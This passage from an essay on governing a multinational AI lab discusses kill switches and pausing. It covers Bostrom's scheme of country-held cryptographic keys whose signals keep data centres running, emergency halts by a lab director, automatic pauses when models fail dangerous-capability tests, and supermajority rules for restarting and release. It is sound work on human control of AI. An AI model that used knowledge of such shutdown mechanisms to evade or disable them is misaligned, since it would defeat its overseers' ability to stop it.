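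Bostrom describes a technical way to enforce such a rule. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signal to the data centres, which would run only while enough signals arrived. If seven countries had keys and the data centres needed six signals, any two countries could stop them by withholding their signals. He proposes this to keep the United States from seizing a company from its foreign investors, but it would work just as well for safety. MacAskill would give all the founders' leaders access to kill switches for a similar reason. He should specify how many of them must act together.

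Even two governments may need days to decide, so the first halt should not wait for them. The lab's director should be able to stop a training run at once, as NASA can act in an emergency on the space station. The halt could also be automatic. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer pause some of its work whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers pause too.

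The founders also need a rule for restarting the lab after a pause. A commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) criticises Anthropic for discussing a pause without saying what would end it. Requiring unanimity would be a bad rule, because a member with a rival project could keep the lab closed indefinitely. It would be better to require the consent of six of the nine founders, the threshold MacAskill wants for major decisions, both to restart and to release a model. This would sometimes delay the release of a safe model, but the lab cannot recall a dangerous one once other people have copied the weights.
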